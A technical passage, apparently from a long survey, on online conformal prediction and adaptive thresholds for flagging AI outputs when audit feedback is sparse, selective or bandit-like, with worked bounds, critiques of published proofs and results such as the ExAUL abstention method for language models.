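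Wang and colleagues also bound the method's expected regret, which is how much more quantile loss it incurs than the best fixed cut-off chosen in hindsight. Quantile loss is a penalty that grows with the distance between the cut-off and the true score. Shrinking the step in proportion to 1/√T makes total regret grow at most in proportion to √T, but the coverage error then falls only in proportion to 1/√T.

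They tested the method on locating a device inside three buildings from the signal strengths of 520 wireless access points. The location model had the most training data for the third building, so they made feedback rarest there, with feedback probabilities of p = 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three buildings. The T = 2,400 cases were spread evenly at random across the buildings, giving about 720 observed answers. The method's miscoverage settled near the 10% target, while that of a Bayesian alternative with the same prior but no coverage guarantee ended above it. The method also had a lower total quantile loss than the weighted rule without a prior.

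Unlike the share-price tests, this one has unequal observation probabilities, so the weights do more than change the step size. It still provides much more feedback than the running example. At the target error rate, 720 observed answers would include about 72 errors, compared with the company's ten audited misses.

### Does the bound hold on every run?

The published bounds for the weighted rule look alike but apply to different quantities. Zhao and colleagues state theirs for the realized error rate, the share of errors in a single run. For a constant step size, they say that this share differs from α by at most B/(γT) + 1/(pT). For the version that adjusts ACI's working level, they say that the bound holds "with probability one". Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form only for the expected error rate.

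The stronger statement is false. Suppose p = 0.01, γ = 0.1, B = 1, α = 0.1 and T = 300. The cut-off starts at 0.5 and every true score is 1, so each prediction set leaves out the true answer until the cut-off rises. According to the statement, the error rate can differ from α by at most (1 + 0.1/0.01)/(0.1 × 300), or about 0.37. But with probability 0.99^300, about 5%, no answer arrives during the run, so the cut-off never moves and the error rate is 100%, which is 0.9 above the target.

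Less extreme runs also break the limit. The first observed answer raises the cut-off by 9, so the number of errors is almost always the number of steps up to and including that answer. A run breaks the limit whenever it has no observed answer in the first 140 steps, which happens in 24% of runs. The average over all runs is about 95 errors out of 300, or 32%, which is 22 percentage points above the target and within the stated limit of 37 points, as the bound in expectation requires.

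The mistake is in the step where Zhao and colleagues hold the full list of errors fixed, including later ones, and average over which answers arrived. They treat each arrival as if it still had probability p_t. But later errors depend on the cut-off, which depends on earlier arrivals, so the list of errors carries information about those arrivals. In the example, an error at step 2 means that no answer arrived at step 1, so the probability of an arrival at step 1 given that error is 0, but the proof uses 0.01.

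The correct calculation conditions only on what happened before each draw, as line 1 of the flagging proof does. It then averages over both the errors and the arrivals, which gives a bound on the expected number of errors. The rest of the proof by Zhao and colleagues is sound, including the part showing that the cut-off stays within a fixed range on every run.

Later papers have mostly adopted the weaker reading. Hou and colleagues restate the result as a bound on the average probability of coverage, taken over the random arrivals. Tu and Giesecke likewise bound the time-averaged probability of an error. Wang and colleagues describe the earlier method as having expected coverage, but in their introduction they promise a "deterministic" guarantee for their own method. One of their corollaries also refers to the deterministic condition, although the supporting theorem covers only the expected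 rate.

This difference matters most when audits are rare. Zhao and colleagues' bound does not show how large the coverage gap may be in the single run an operator will have, although they say it shows how large the gap may be when human feedback is infrequent.

The pathwise claim cannot be proved when audits are random, because it must hold for every possible run. If a system ever releases outputs before receiving an audit verdict, there is some chance that no audit will find a miss, and the system then gets no feedback that would make it stricter. In the running example, that chance was about one in 40,000, which is small enough to ignore in most uses.

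### From an average to a probability

A pathwise guarantee does survive for the weighted count of audited misses. Adding up the updates without taking an average gives

(sum of m_t A_t/p_t over the first T outputs) = αT + (τ_1 − τ_{T+1})/γ.

This holds exactly on every run, and the threshold still cannot fall below −g. With g = 0.05 and N = 1,000, the auditors can therefore never find more than 20 misses, even if an adversary chooses the outputs. The only uncertainty is how well the audited misses represent the unaudited ones.

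An operator can calculate the weighted count from how far the threshold has moved. If the threshold starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.4, the weighted count is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.0005 = 200 above the allowance, so the company's estimate is 1,200 misses. If the threshold ends where it began, the estimate equals the allowance.

The error of this estimate depends mainly on the number of audited misses. Of 1,000 misses, the auditors find ten on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. Since each audited miss counts as 100, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 315 misses, or just under 0.32 percentage points. When the system is on target, the standard deviation of the estimated miss rate is roughly √(α/N), so quadrupling the number of audits halves it.

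The running sum of these audit errors is a martingale, meaning that its next change has an expected value of zero given everything so far. The errors are not independent, because earlier audit draws affect later outputs through the threshold, but several standard inequalities for martingales still apply. One is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies to online calibration with wrong labels. In its usual form, the inequality uses only the largest possible range of each change. Here, an unaudited miss adds 1 to the undercount and an audited miss subtracts 99, so the range is 100. Over 100,000 outputs, the resulting 95% margin is 39 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a 1% target.

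Freedman's inequality does better because it also uses the variance, and an output that is not a miss contributes none. Let C = αT + (τ_1 + g)/γ, which is the most that the weighted count can reach. The probability that the true number of misses reaches C + x is at most

exp(−x² / (2((C + x)(1 − p)/p + x/3))).

To see why, we can stop the run when the number of misses reaches C + x. The weighted count is still at most C, so the audits have undercounted by at least x. Each miss contributes a variance of (1 − p)/p, which gives the first term in the inner brackets. The second term is small because no single output can add more than 1 to the undercount.

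The next table applies this formula to α = 1%, p = 1%, τ_1 = 0.5 and g = 0.05. The last column gives a limit that the realized miss rate stays below with at least 95% probability.

| Outputs T | N = pT | Limit if every output is checked, same drop per miss | Limit on expected miss rate | Limit with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.01% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.001% | 1.11% | 1.40% |
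| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 1.0001% | 1.01% | 1.09% |

In the running example, the 95% limit is above the 3% of outputs that are faulty, so a system that released everything would also meet it. Raising g to 0.5 lowers the limit to 2.4% but causes the violent reactions described earlier. These limits allow for the worst possible stream and for a threshold that ends at its lowest point. A typical run may do much better, but 1,000 audits are too few to guarantee that without further assumptions about the stream.

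Skalse and colleagues also give high-probability bounds in addition to their result on expected coverage. A company that will run its system only once needs such a bound, because expected coverage is an average over possible runs and its single run could fall below that average.

In longer runs, chance becomes the main source of uncertainty because the slack in the expected bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the standard deviation of the estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. For g = 0.05, the two are equal after about 12,000 audits, and beyond that point a larger step would bring little benefit. The total number of misses above the allowance had a fixed limit when every output was checked, but with random audits its typical deviation grows in proportion to √T.

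Since √T grows more slowly than T, the effect on the miss rate disappears as T grows. If every audit probability stays above some fixed positive number, the law of large numbers for martingales implies that the average audit error converges to 0 with probability one, and so the long-run miss rate is at or below α with probability one. In this sense, Zhao and colleagues are right that coverage reaches its target in the long run, although their bound for a finite run is incorrect. Convergence may fail if the company lets its audit probability shrink toward zero.

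## What if the system's own decision determines which labels arrive?

With random audits, the company randomly chooses which outputs people check. In many deployments the flagging decision determines this instead, because reviewers see only what the system flags, or customers judge only what it releases. Whether ACI still works depends on whether the labels come from flagged or released outputs.

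The miss-rate guarantee needs the value of m_t for each output. This value is always 0 for a flagged output, faulty or not, so ACI needs verdicts only on released outputs.

*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) draws the same distinction for prediction sets. A rule that directly moves the cut-off needs to know only whether each set contained the true answer, not what the answer was.

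### When reviewers see only flagged outputs

Many companies send only flagged outputs to reviewers. If the software updates the threshold after each review, it never records a miss, because misses are unflagged outputs and nobody reviews those. Every review therefore raises the threshold by γα. With γ = 0.005 and α = 1%, each rise is 0.00005, so 10,000 reviews raise the threshold from 0.5 to 1. Soon afterwards the system flags nothing, the reviews stop, and the threshold stops changing.

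If 5% of outputs were flagged throughout, those 10,000 reviews would take 200,000 outputs, but the drift would slow as flags became rarer. The drift is much faster if the software also records m_t = 0 for every released output that has no verdict. The threshold then reaches 1 after 10,000 outputs, a tenth of the way through the running example. The remaining 90,000 outputs contain about 2,700 faults, and nearly all of them reach customers.

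The company's dashboard would show zero misses the whole time. The recorded misses would satisfy ACI's bound, since the bound is only arithmetic on whatever the software records. Other figures might even improve, because a rising threshold leaves a larger share of justified flags if higher scores do go with more faults. Capping the threshold at 1 does not help, because the recorded miss count is still zero.

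Counting every fault that reviewers find as a miss would cause the opposite problem. In the running example, 40% of flagged outputs are faulty, far above the 1% target, so the threshold would fall. Even once every output was flagged, 3% of reviews would find a fault, still above the target, so the threshold would keep falling.

### Apple tasting

Learning theorists call this kind of feedback apple tasting. A taster must decide whether to taste or discard each apple, and finds out whether it was rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a formal model in which a learner predicts 0 or 1 for each case and sees the true label only after predicting 1. One of its examples is predicting reoffending. If a court keeps someone in prison because of such a prediction, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended if released.

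A flagging system fits the model in two ways. If reviewers see only flagged outputs, flagging corresponds to tasting, and misses stay hidden. If verdicts arrive only for released outputs, releasing corresponds to tasting, and unnecessary flags stay hidden. The feedback is equally incomplete in both cases, but the company wants to limit misses, which are hidden only in the first.

The standard remedy is to taste some apples that the learner would otherwise discard. Raman and colleagues restate a bound that Helmbold and colleagues proved for this approach in 2000. If a learner that sees every label makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ oversights, then a randomized version with apple-tasting feedback makes an expected total of at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) mistakes over T cases.

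The second term comes from balancing wasted tastings against oversights. Suppose that, with probability p, the learner tastes an apple it would otherwise have discarded. It then wastes at most pT tastings, and it overlooks about 1/p cases for each oversight it discovers, or M₋/p in total. The sum is smallest when p = √(M₋/T). With 100,000 outputs and M₋ = 10, p is 1%. Wasted tastings and oversights then number about 1,000 each, so a learner that would overlook ten faults with full feedback may make about 2,000 extra mistakes without it.

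This bound assumes that some rule in a known class labels every case correctly. Raman and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the best achievable regret still grows roughly as √T. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) extends the model to a learner that also chooses which case to label next. But these results count unnecessary flags and misses together, so they do not guarantee that misses stay below 1% of outputs. A flagging system can still use the random tasting.

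### Repairing the drift with random extra flags

Suppose the software flags each output below the threshold anyway with probability p, chosen at random, and a reviewer checks it before release. Each fault found this way represents (1 − p)/p faults that went out, or 99 when p is 1%. The weight is 99 and not 100 because the reviewer stops the fault that was found. The update becomes

τ_{t+1} = τ_t + γ(α − F_t(1 − p)/p),

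where F_t is 1 when a random extra flag finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The average of the weighted term over the random draw equals the chance that output t becomes a miss, so the earlier bound on the expected miss rate carries over. With γ = 0.0005 and p = 1%, the limit is again 2.1%. In the setting of Skalse and colleagues, labels have a similar price, since each request for one replaces a prediction.

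Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use the same design to control misses per faulty output. Reviewers check every output with low confidence and a random fraction p of the rest. Let β be the share of faults allowed to escape, which is one third in the running example. Written for a suspicion threshold, their rule has three cases:

- A fault above the threshold raises the threshold by γβ.
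- A fault found by a random check lowers it by γ(1 − p − β)/p.
- A sound output leaves it unchanged.

Reviews of flagged outputs help here because they supply most of the known faults in the denominator. On average, the threshold falls by γ times the number of escaped faults above the allowance. Adding up the updates gives the theorem that the expected number of escaped faults, divided by the expected number n of all faults, differs from β by at most (1/γ + 1/p)/n.

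Unlike ACI's limit for flagging, this one works in both directions. A system that flags only its random 1% lets 99% of faults escape, well above the target, so the faults it finds by chance bring the threshold back down. This correction plays the same role as the empty prediction set in ordinary conformal prediction.

With 3,000 faults, p = 1% and γ = 0.005, the limit is 300/3,000, or 10 percentage points, so expected misses lie between 700 and 1,300. However, one fault found by a random check lowers the threshold by 0.33, a large jump like those that rare audits caused earlier. With only 300 faults, the limit is 100 percentage points, which any miss rate would satisfy. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be weak when faults are rare.

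### When every released output gets a verdict

Now suppose customers report every fault they receive, and nobody reviews flagged outputs. The company then knows every m_t, so ACI's pathwise guarantee holds as it did with full checking. The guarantee no longer holds if customers don't report some faults.

The company still cannot see how many of its flags were unnecessary, because customers' verdicts don't reveal them. The running example has 3,000 such flags.

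If the company wants to limit faults per released output, the threshold should move only after a release, because flagged outputs don't count toward that rate. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a general rule of this type, in which the user reports only selected predictions and wants few errors among them. For a constant step size γ and scores between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the error share among N selected cases is at most α + (1 + γ)/(γN) on every run. With 95,000 released outputs and γ = 0.005, the error share exceeds α by at most about 0.21 percentage points.

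This rule can freeze. Once the threshold falls to 0 or below, the system releases nothing, so the threshold never moves again. Humbert and colleagues show that any useful method with such a guarantee on every sequence must carry some risk of freezing. They suggest restarting with settings based on the data so far. Each restart would allow up to another 201 extra misses at this step size.

### Finding a cheap option from its own results

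A company that sees verdicts only on released outputs may also want to flag as few outputs as possible. Gollapudi and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, where a player chooses one of n options at each step and sees only the result of that choice. In flagging, the options could be eleven thresholds from 0 to 1, with a penalty of 1 for each flag and a success whenever the output is not a miss.

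Their method keeps a price λ on misses. The price rises by η(1 − α) after a miss and falls by ηα otherwise, where η is the step size. At each step the method picks the option with the lowest value of

estimated cost − λ × estimated chance of success.

The method uses optimistic estimates for options with few trials, so that it tries them. When λ reaches an upper limit Λ, the method stops optimizing and takes an option that always succeeds, such as flagging everything. When λ falls to 0 or below, the method takes an option that always fails. These boundary actions keep λ within a fixed range, so the method never has to clip λ and the telescoping sum stays exact.

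To show the effect of clipping, the researchers give an example in which an option that costs half as much as the safe one succeeds 4,000 times in a row, then starts to fail. If the software clips λ at 2, λ never rises enough to outweigh the option's good record. For the next 1,000 steps, the method chooses either that option or one that always fails, and every step is a failure. With the boundary rule, λ reaches its limit and the method switches to the safe option.

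For any sequence, the success rate over L consecutive steps stays within (Λ + 2η)/(ηL) of the target. Flagging has no option that always fails, so only the upper limit on misses over the whole run applies to it, as with ACI.

The new result is a bound on cost. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the inputs are independent draws from a fixed source, the expected total cost exceeds that of the lowest-cost valid mix of options by at most the order of (1/α)√(nT log(nT)). For a threshold on a continuous scale, the excess grows roughly as T^(2/3) if the expected cost changes smoothly with the threshold. A simpler version that uses data on successes but not costs has a rate of T^(3/4), under further assumptions.

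These rates are for targets that are not close to 0 or 1, and they become very weak at a 1% target. The proof of the flagging bound sets Λ = 1/α = 100 and η = 1/√T, so the limit on the miss rate is about 100/√T above the target. That is 32 percentage points for 100,000 outputs, and reducing it to 0.1 percentage points would take ten billion outputs. With eleven thresholds, the flagging bound for 100,000 outputs is about 390,000 flags before constants, nearly four times the number of outputs. A company could choose a larger η to tighten the limit on the miss rate, but the proof of the flagging bound would no longer apply.

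### When the true label appears only inside the prediction set

Some systems learn more than whether they succeeded or failed. A search tool might show a user several documents, and the user either picks the right one or reports that it is missing. The tool learns the true answer only if its prediction set contained it. This is called semi-bandit feedback. With just two labels, "sound" and "faulty", it would be the same as full feedback, because ruling out one label reveals the other, so the distinction matters when there are many possible answers.

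The tool still detects every miscoverage, so moving the cut-off directly keeps ACI's pathwise guarantee. Finding small prediction sets is the difficult part. An estimate of the score distribution built only from revealed answers leaves out the cases with poor scores, so it suggests a stricter cut-off, which hides more of those cases.

Ge and colleagues address this problem, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) addresses it under different assumptions.

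| | Ge and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | True answer if the set contains it, otherwise notice of a miscoverage | The same |
| Data | Independent draws from a fixed source | Any sequence, including one that reacts to past choices |
| Method | Start with every answer in the set and shrink it cautiously | Choose among K cut-offs at random, favouring those with low past loss |
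| Stated guarantee | Coverage target met at every step, with probability at least 1 − 2/T | Average miscoverage close to or below the target, with high probability |

Ge and colleagues replace each hidden score with the current cut-off. This loses nothing important as long as the cut-off is more lenient than the ideal one, because the method needs the number of scores below the ideal cut-off, not their values. To keep the cut-off more lenient than the ideal one, the method adds a margin of √(log T/t) to the estimated miscoverage rate at step t. The method's sets can shrink but never grow. The regret is at most of order √(T log T) if the loss changes smoothly with the miscoverage rate. This condition rules out using set size itself as the loss.

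The margin makes the method less useful for strict error targets. In the researchers' tests, with 10,000 steps and a 10% target, the set must contain every answer for about the first 920 steps. With 100,000 steps and a 1% target, the margin is still 1.07% at the end, which exceeds the target, so the method would never exclude any answer.

The method met the 90% coverage target in tests on image classification, document retrieval and auction prices. A direct cut-off rule with shrinking steps also met it in all three, but converged more slowly. A version of ACI that ranked scores using only the revealed answers fell short in all three, which is surprising because ACI's proof does not require accurate ranks. With a step size of 0.01, average coverage over 10,000 steps should be within 0.91 percentage points of the target. A larger shortfall could occur only if the step was smaller or the software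 did not include every answer when the working level fell below 0.

### A circular proof for adversarial data

Yang and colleagues drop the assumption of a fixed source. They give each cut-off a loss that combines miscoverage with set size, then use a bandit algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T. The algorithm can learn about several cut-offs from one observation, because a revealed answer shows how every cut-off would have performed, and a miscoverage shows that every stricter cut-off would also have failed.

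The step from low regret to coverage has a gap. Let M be the number of miscoverages in T steps. Their lemma limits M/T − α to the average regret, plus a term for set size, plus a remainder. By the paper's own definition, this remainder is

α × (M/T) × ((1 − α)/α − (T − M)/M),

which simplifies to M/T − α. The quantity that the lemma is meant to limit therefore appears on both sides and cancels. The researchers treat the remainder as a small constant and report that it shrinks in their experiments, but this only restates that measured miscoverage approached the target.

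A direct comparison with the cut-off that includes every answer gives a valid bound. Apart from the set-size terms, the loss is (1 − α)(1 − 2α) higher for a miscoverage than for a covered case. The miscoverage rate is therefore at most the sum of the average regret and the set-size term, divided by (1 − α)(1 − 2α). If the average regret and the set-size term both shrink to zero, so does the miscoverage rate, so the sets eventually become larger than the target requires.

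In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method's miscoverage approached the 15% target over 50,000 steps, even when the scoring function changed over time. A method with full feedback also approached the target, with smaller sets. Ge and colleagues' method became increasingly conservative after the change. On a smaller dataset of aircraft-wing noise, the new method kept miscoverage below its 10% target but produced larger sets than the alternatives. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results, since the corrected bound allows miscoverage of at least 60% with the 200 cut-offs used on ImageNet.

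### Language models that learn when to abstain

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) applies bandit methods to a language model that may reply "I don't know". Users give a thumbs up or down to each answer they see. The method, ExAUL, aims to limit the share of wrong answers among those given, which corresponds to faults per released output.

ExAUL treats each of 1,000 possible thresholds as an option and draws one at random for every question. The loss is 0 for a correct answer, λ/(1 + λ) for a wrong answer and (1 + λα)/(1 + λ) for an abstention, where α is the target, λ = √T and T is the number of questions. With 15,000 questions and a 10% target, the loss is 0.992 for a wrong answer and 0.107 for an abstention. Answering therefore has the lower expected loss when the chance of an error is below about 10.8%, slightly above the target.

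The method can use a single thumbs up or down to evaluate many thresholds, which the researchers call feedback unlocking. Suppose an answer has a suspicion score of 0.3 and the system releases it. Every threshold above 0.3 would have released the same answer, so the user's verdict applies to all of them. If the system withholds the answer, every threshold of 0.3 or lower would have withheld it too, and the loss for withholding is known without a verdict.

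ExAUL uses inverse-probability weighting to correct for the feedback it does not receive. If the thresholds above 0.3 had an 80% chance of selection, ExAUL weights the verdict by roughly 1/0.8 for each of them. Because ExAUL draws its threshold at random, the system sometimes releases an answer that the most likely threshold would withhold, the opposite of a random extra flag. With H thresholds, unlocking reduces the regret bound from order √(TH log H) to √(T log H), a factor of about 32 for 1,000 thresholds.

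The conversion from regret to risk uses the threshold that always abstains. Low regret means that ExAUL's total loss is not much higher than this threshold's loss. Let V be the number of wrong answers minus α times the number of answers given. Writing out the two losses and cancelling the common terms gives

V ≤ (number of answers given + (1 + λ) × regret)/λ.

With λ = √T and regret of order √T, the excess V is also of order √T, so its effect on the error rate disappears as T grows. This argument is sound even when the questions depend on the system's past behaviour.

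For short runs with strict targets, the limit is loose. In the running example, with 95,000 released outputs and 1,000 thresholds, faults per released output could exceed the target by about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Under the rule by Humbert and colleagues, the excess is at most 0.21 points on every run with the same verdicts, but the rule can freeze. ExAUL keeps some chance of releasing outputs, and its regret bound also penalizes needless abstention.

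Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. Another language model judged the answers in place of a user, and its verdicts matched human ones on 91.7% of the roughly 4,300 answers checked. When the stream switched abruptly from the easier questions to the harder ones, the error rate rose sharply for a bandit method without unlocking, while ExAUL kept it under control.

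In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with a 10% target, ExAUL's error rate fell steadily to about 11%. Without abstention, the error rate stayed around 19%. The next table shows the share of wrong answers in mixed streams of 60,000 questions, again with a 10% target.

| Model and order of questions | 20% harder questions | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, mixed throughout | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
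| GPT-5.4, easier questions first | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mixed throughout | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, easier questions first | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

The error rate on each type of question hardly changed with the mix. It was about 16–21% on the harder questions and 5–7% on the easier ones, so the overall rate mostly followed the share of harder questions. A method that tracked the overall rate closely would have abstained more as harder questions became common. The largest excess, 3.8 percentage points, is consistent with the theorem, which allows at least 5.3 points for a run of this length at 95% confidence.

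## What can be known when the audited outputs are not a random sample?

Many companies get their verdicts on outputs that were not chosen at random. Customers complain about some answers, auditors skip cases that would take an hour to verify, and engineers keep the feedback they happen to collect. If the company recorded everything that influenced the chance that an output was checked, it can correct for the uneven selection. If that chance depended on whether the output was faulty, or on something nobody recorded, the company could not determine the true miss rate even with unlimited data of the same kind.

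### When the company knows the audit chances

Suppose the auditors in the running example concentrate on suspicious outputs. They check a random 4% of the 15,000 released outputs with the highest scores and a random 0.5% of the other 80,000, for 1,000 audits in all. If the first group contains 700 misses and the second 300, the auditors find 28 and 1.5 of them on average. The raw miss rate in the audits is then 29.5 in 1,000, or almost 3%, while the true rate among released outputs is 1.05%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this bias by dividing each group's count by its audit rate, which on average gives the

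 correct total of 28/0.04 + 1.5/0.005 = 1,000 misses.

If nobody recorded the audit probabilities, but they depended only on the score group, the company could estimate them from the share of outputs audited in each group. This requires overlap, meaning that every group has some chance of an audit. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) develops an evaluation method for this kind of selection, where recorded features determine the chance of a label.

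The correction fails when the people who choose the cases use information that the record lacks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a judge who sees more than the algorithm does. The paper derives only bounds for that situation, but it obtains exact values when selection is random within recorded groups and overlap holds. A company can correct the bias from an auditor who skips long answers, because it can record length, but not the bias from one who skips answers that "look hard".

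Medical researchers have long called this problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients receive the definitive diagnosis.

### The Manski interval

Let π be the share of outputs with a verdict and m the share of misses among them. The true miss rate is

πm + (1 − π) × (share of misses among the unchecked outputs).

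Without further assumptions, the rate among unaudited outputs can be anything from 0 to 1, so the true rate can lie anywhere between πm and πm + 1 − π. If 1% of outputs are audited (π) and the rate among them is 1% (m), the true rate can be anywhere from 0.01% to 99.01%.

Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived this interval and applied it to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men and six months later found 64 of them again, of whom 21 had a home. The share of all 106 with a home was therefore between 21/106 and 63/106, or 20% to 59%. The interval was informative because the interviewers had found most of the men. Its width is 1 − π, the share of missing answers, regardless of what the answers are. Checking 1% of ten million outputs therefore gives an interval as wide as checking 1% of 100,000.

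Tu and Giesecke prove that no analysis of the observed data can narrow the interval. They construct a family of possible worlds that differ only in how many of the unaudited outputs are misses. Nobody sees those outputs, so all verdicts and later decisions have the same distribution in every world. Giving every output some chance of an audit doesn't solve the problem. When π and m are both 1%, each miss in the worst world has about one chance in 10,000 of being audited, while every output that is not a miss is audited.

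Their proof does not cover flagged outputs, which can never be misses. In the running example, 5,000 outputs are flagged and 1,000 others are audited, ten of which are misses. The remaining 94,000 are unknown, so the interval for the miss rate shrinks to 0.01% to 94.01%. In general, the upper end falls by the share of outputs flagged. To prove this way that the miss rate is at most 1%, the company could leave at most 990 outputs neither flagged nor audited, so with 1,000 audits it would have to flag at least 98,010.

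Outside knowledge can help much more. If the company knew that only 3,000 outputs were faulty, and reviewers had found 2,000 of them among the flagged outputs, there could be at most 1,000 misses. But the total includes faulty outputs that nobody has checked, so the company cannot learn it from the flags and audits alone.

### Skipped cases in a random audit

The interval also applies to a random audit that the auditors don't finish. Suppose the software draws 1,000 released outputs, and the auditors check 900, find six misses and skip the 100 hardest. The share of misses in the draw is then between 0.6% and 10.6%. Every ten skipped cases raise the upper end by one percentage point, which equals the company's entire target.

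The company could count each skipped case as a miss. This keeps the upper limit valid because the count can only be too high. But if the auditors always skipped one case in ten, recorded misses would make up at least 10% of releases, and the threshold would fall until the system released no more than about a tenth of its outputs.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers it rarely credible to assume that data are missing at random when researchers have only observed a population. He sees scientific consensus only for an ideal randomized experiment, where everyone complies and nobody drops out. For an audit, that means drawing outputs at random and checking every one drawn.

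### What random feedback adds

Tu and Giesecke's own method, W-TQA (weighted temporal quantile adjustment), is an example of what is possible when feedback is assumed to be random. It forecasts one series, the target, using many similar series, its peers. The peers' outcomes arrive at every step, but the target's may never arrive. The method weights the peers' current conformal scores, giving more weight to peers whose past features resemble the target's. ACI's working level, updated when the target's outcome arrives, determines which weighted quantile of these scores becomes the cut-off.

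When ACI would return every possible answer, W-TQA instead uses the largest peer score as its cut-off. The resulting set is more useful but can miss the correct answer, so the proof assumes that the chance of such a miss stays below α by some margin ζ. In the experiments, α was 10%, and the target's score exceeded every peer's score in at most 1.81% of cases.

If outcomes are also missing completely at random, so that each arrives with the same probability π whatever it is, the average probability of a miss over T steps exceeds α by at most

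(α + γ(1 − α) + γ/(8ζ))/(πγT).

In a test on hourly share returns, the target miss rate α was 10%, γ was 0.01, and a fifth of the outcomes arrived over 500 steps. If ζ is close to α, the formula allows the miss rate to exceed the target by up to about 12 percentage points. The measured miss rate was 7.4%, below the target.

If feedback is not random, another term appears. Let a_t be the chance that outcome t arrives, given everything about that case, including whether it is a miss. The average miss rate then changes by

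−(1/π) × the average covariance of a_t and m_t.

When misses are more likely to be seen than other cases, the covariance is positive and the true miss rate is lower than the rate observed in the feedback. The true rate is higher if misses are less likely to be seen. The term is largest, at (1 − π)(1 − α), when every hidden case is a miss. With π and α both at 1%, it adds 98.01 percentage points to the target, which again gives the upper end of the Manski interval.

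Assumptions other than random feedback can also work. *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness* (2026) studies outcomes for pairs, such as links between people, and allows unobserved factors to influence which outcomes are missing. It relies on joint exchangeability, meaning that renaming the people would not change the probabilities. A stream of outputs from an assistant whose users and software change does not have this symmetry.

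### Why W-TQA passed its stress tests

Tu and Giesecke also tested W-TQA with feedback that violated their assumption. They ranked the steps in three datasets by difficulty, measured by average forecast error over all targets. In one version, the chance that outcomes arrived rose from about 12% at the easiest step to 88% at the hardest, and in the other it fell from 88% to 12%. The coverage target was 90%, and the last two columns show results for the tenth of targets with the lowest coverage.

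| Dataset | Average, easy steps mostly seen | Average, hard steps mostly seen | Worst tenth, easy steps mostly seen | Worst tenth, hard steps mostly seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly US share returns | 91.7% | 92.0% | 87.0% | 87.5% |
| Daily food sales | 91.5% | 92.3% | 86.1% | 87.6% |
| Half-hourly electricity use | 92.4% | 92.5% | 86.5% | 86.2% |

Average coverage stayed above the target in all six tests, and the researchers describe the method as robust to these violations. This is compatible with their impossibility result, which shows only that a high hidden miss rate could produce the same data, not how often that happens.

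The tests also produced only a small bias. If the probability of a miss had risen linearly from zero at the easiest step to 20% at the hardest, the covariance term would have been about 2.8 percentage points, compared with a maximum of 45 for these settings. The actual link between difficulty and misses was probably weaker, because difficulty was averaged over at least 100 targets and each miss concerned only one. Still, average coverage was lower in all three datasets when the hard steps were mostly hidden, as the sign of the term predicts, with a largest difference of 0.8 points.

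Feedback also made little difference to whether W-TQA met its average target. With no feedback from the targets, the peer weights alone gave average coverage of 92.7%, 91.3% and 93.3% on the three datasets. Feedback mattered more for the worst tenth. With feedback on a random fifth of outcomes, W-TQA covered about 85% of cases in that group, compared with 70–77% for the peer weights alone.

A flagging system with a 1% audit rate has no peer systems to supply the missing verdicts. Its operator might use verdicts from a similar product, but Tu and Giesecke prove that observed data cannot establish whether peers resemble the target system either.

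### A sensitivity formula

A company with selective labels can calculate how strong the selection would have to be to do serious damage. Suppose that an output that is not a miss gets a label with probability c, and a miss gets one with probability rc. If the true miss rate is μ, misses make up rμ/(rμ + 1 − μ) of the labelled outputs. Unweighted ACI, which moves its threshold only when a label arrives, brings this share to α. Solving for μ gives

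μ = α/(α + r(1 − α)).

The table uses α = 1%. The last column applies the rate to 100,000 outputs of which 3,000 are faulty.

| r | True miss rate where ACI settles | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2% | 3,000 (all faults) |
| 0.25 | 3.9% | 3,000 (all faults) |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 1,980 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.50% | 503 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 252 |

For r below about 0.33, the formula gives a rate above 3%, which is higher than the number of faults allows. The threshold then keeps rising until the system flags nothing. An r above 1 is safe for customers but produces more flags than the target requires.

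The formula treats a flagged output like any other non-miss, so each one should enter the update with probability c, decided by a random draw. Suppose the company instead entered all 5,000 flagged outputs, along with the verdicts from 950 random audits, ten of which found misses. The recorded miss rate would be 0.17%, and the threshold would rise even though the system was exactly on target.

A similar result holds for the weighted update. If each missed fault's true chance of being audited is at least k times the recorded p_t, the earlier proof still works, but its upper limit on the expected miss rate is divided by k. With k = 0.5, the limit in the running example rises from 2.1% to 4.2%.

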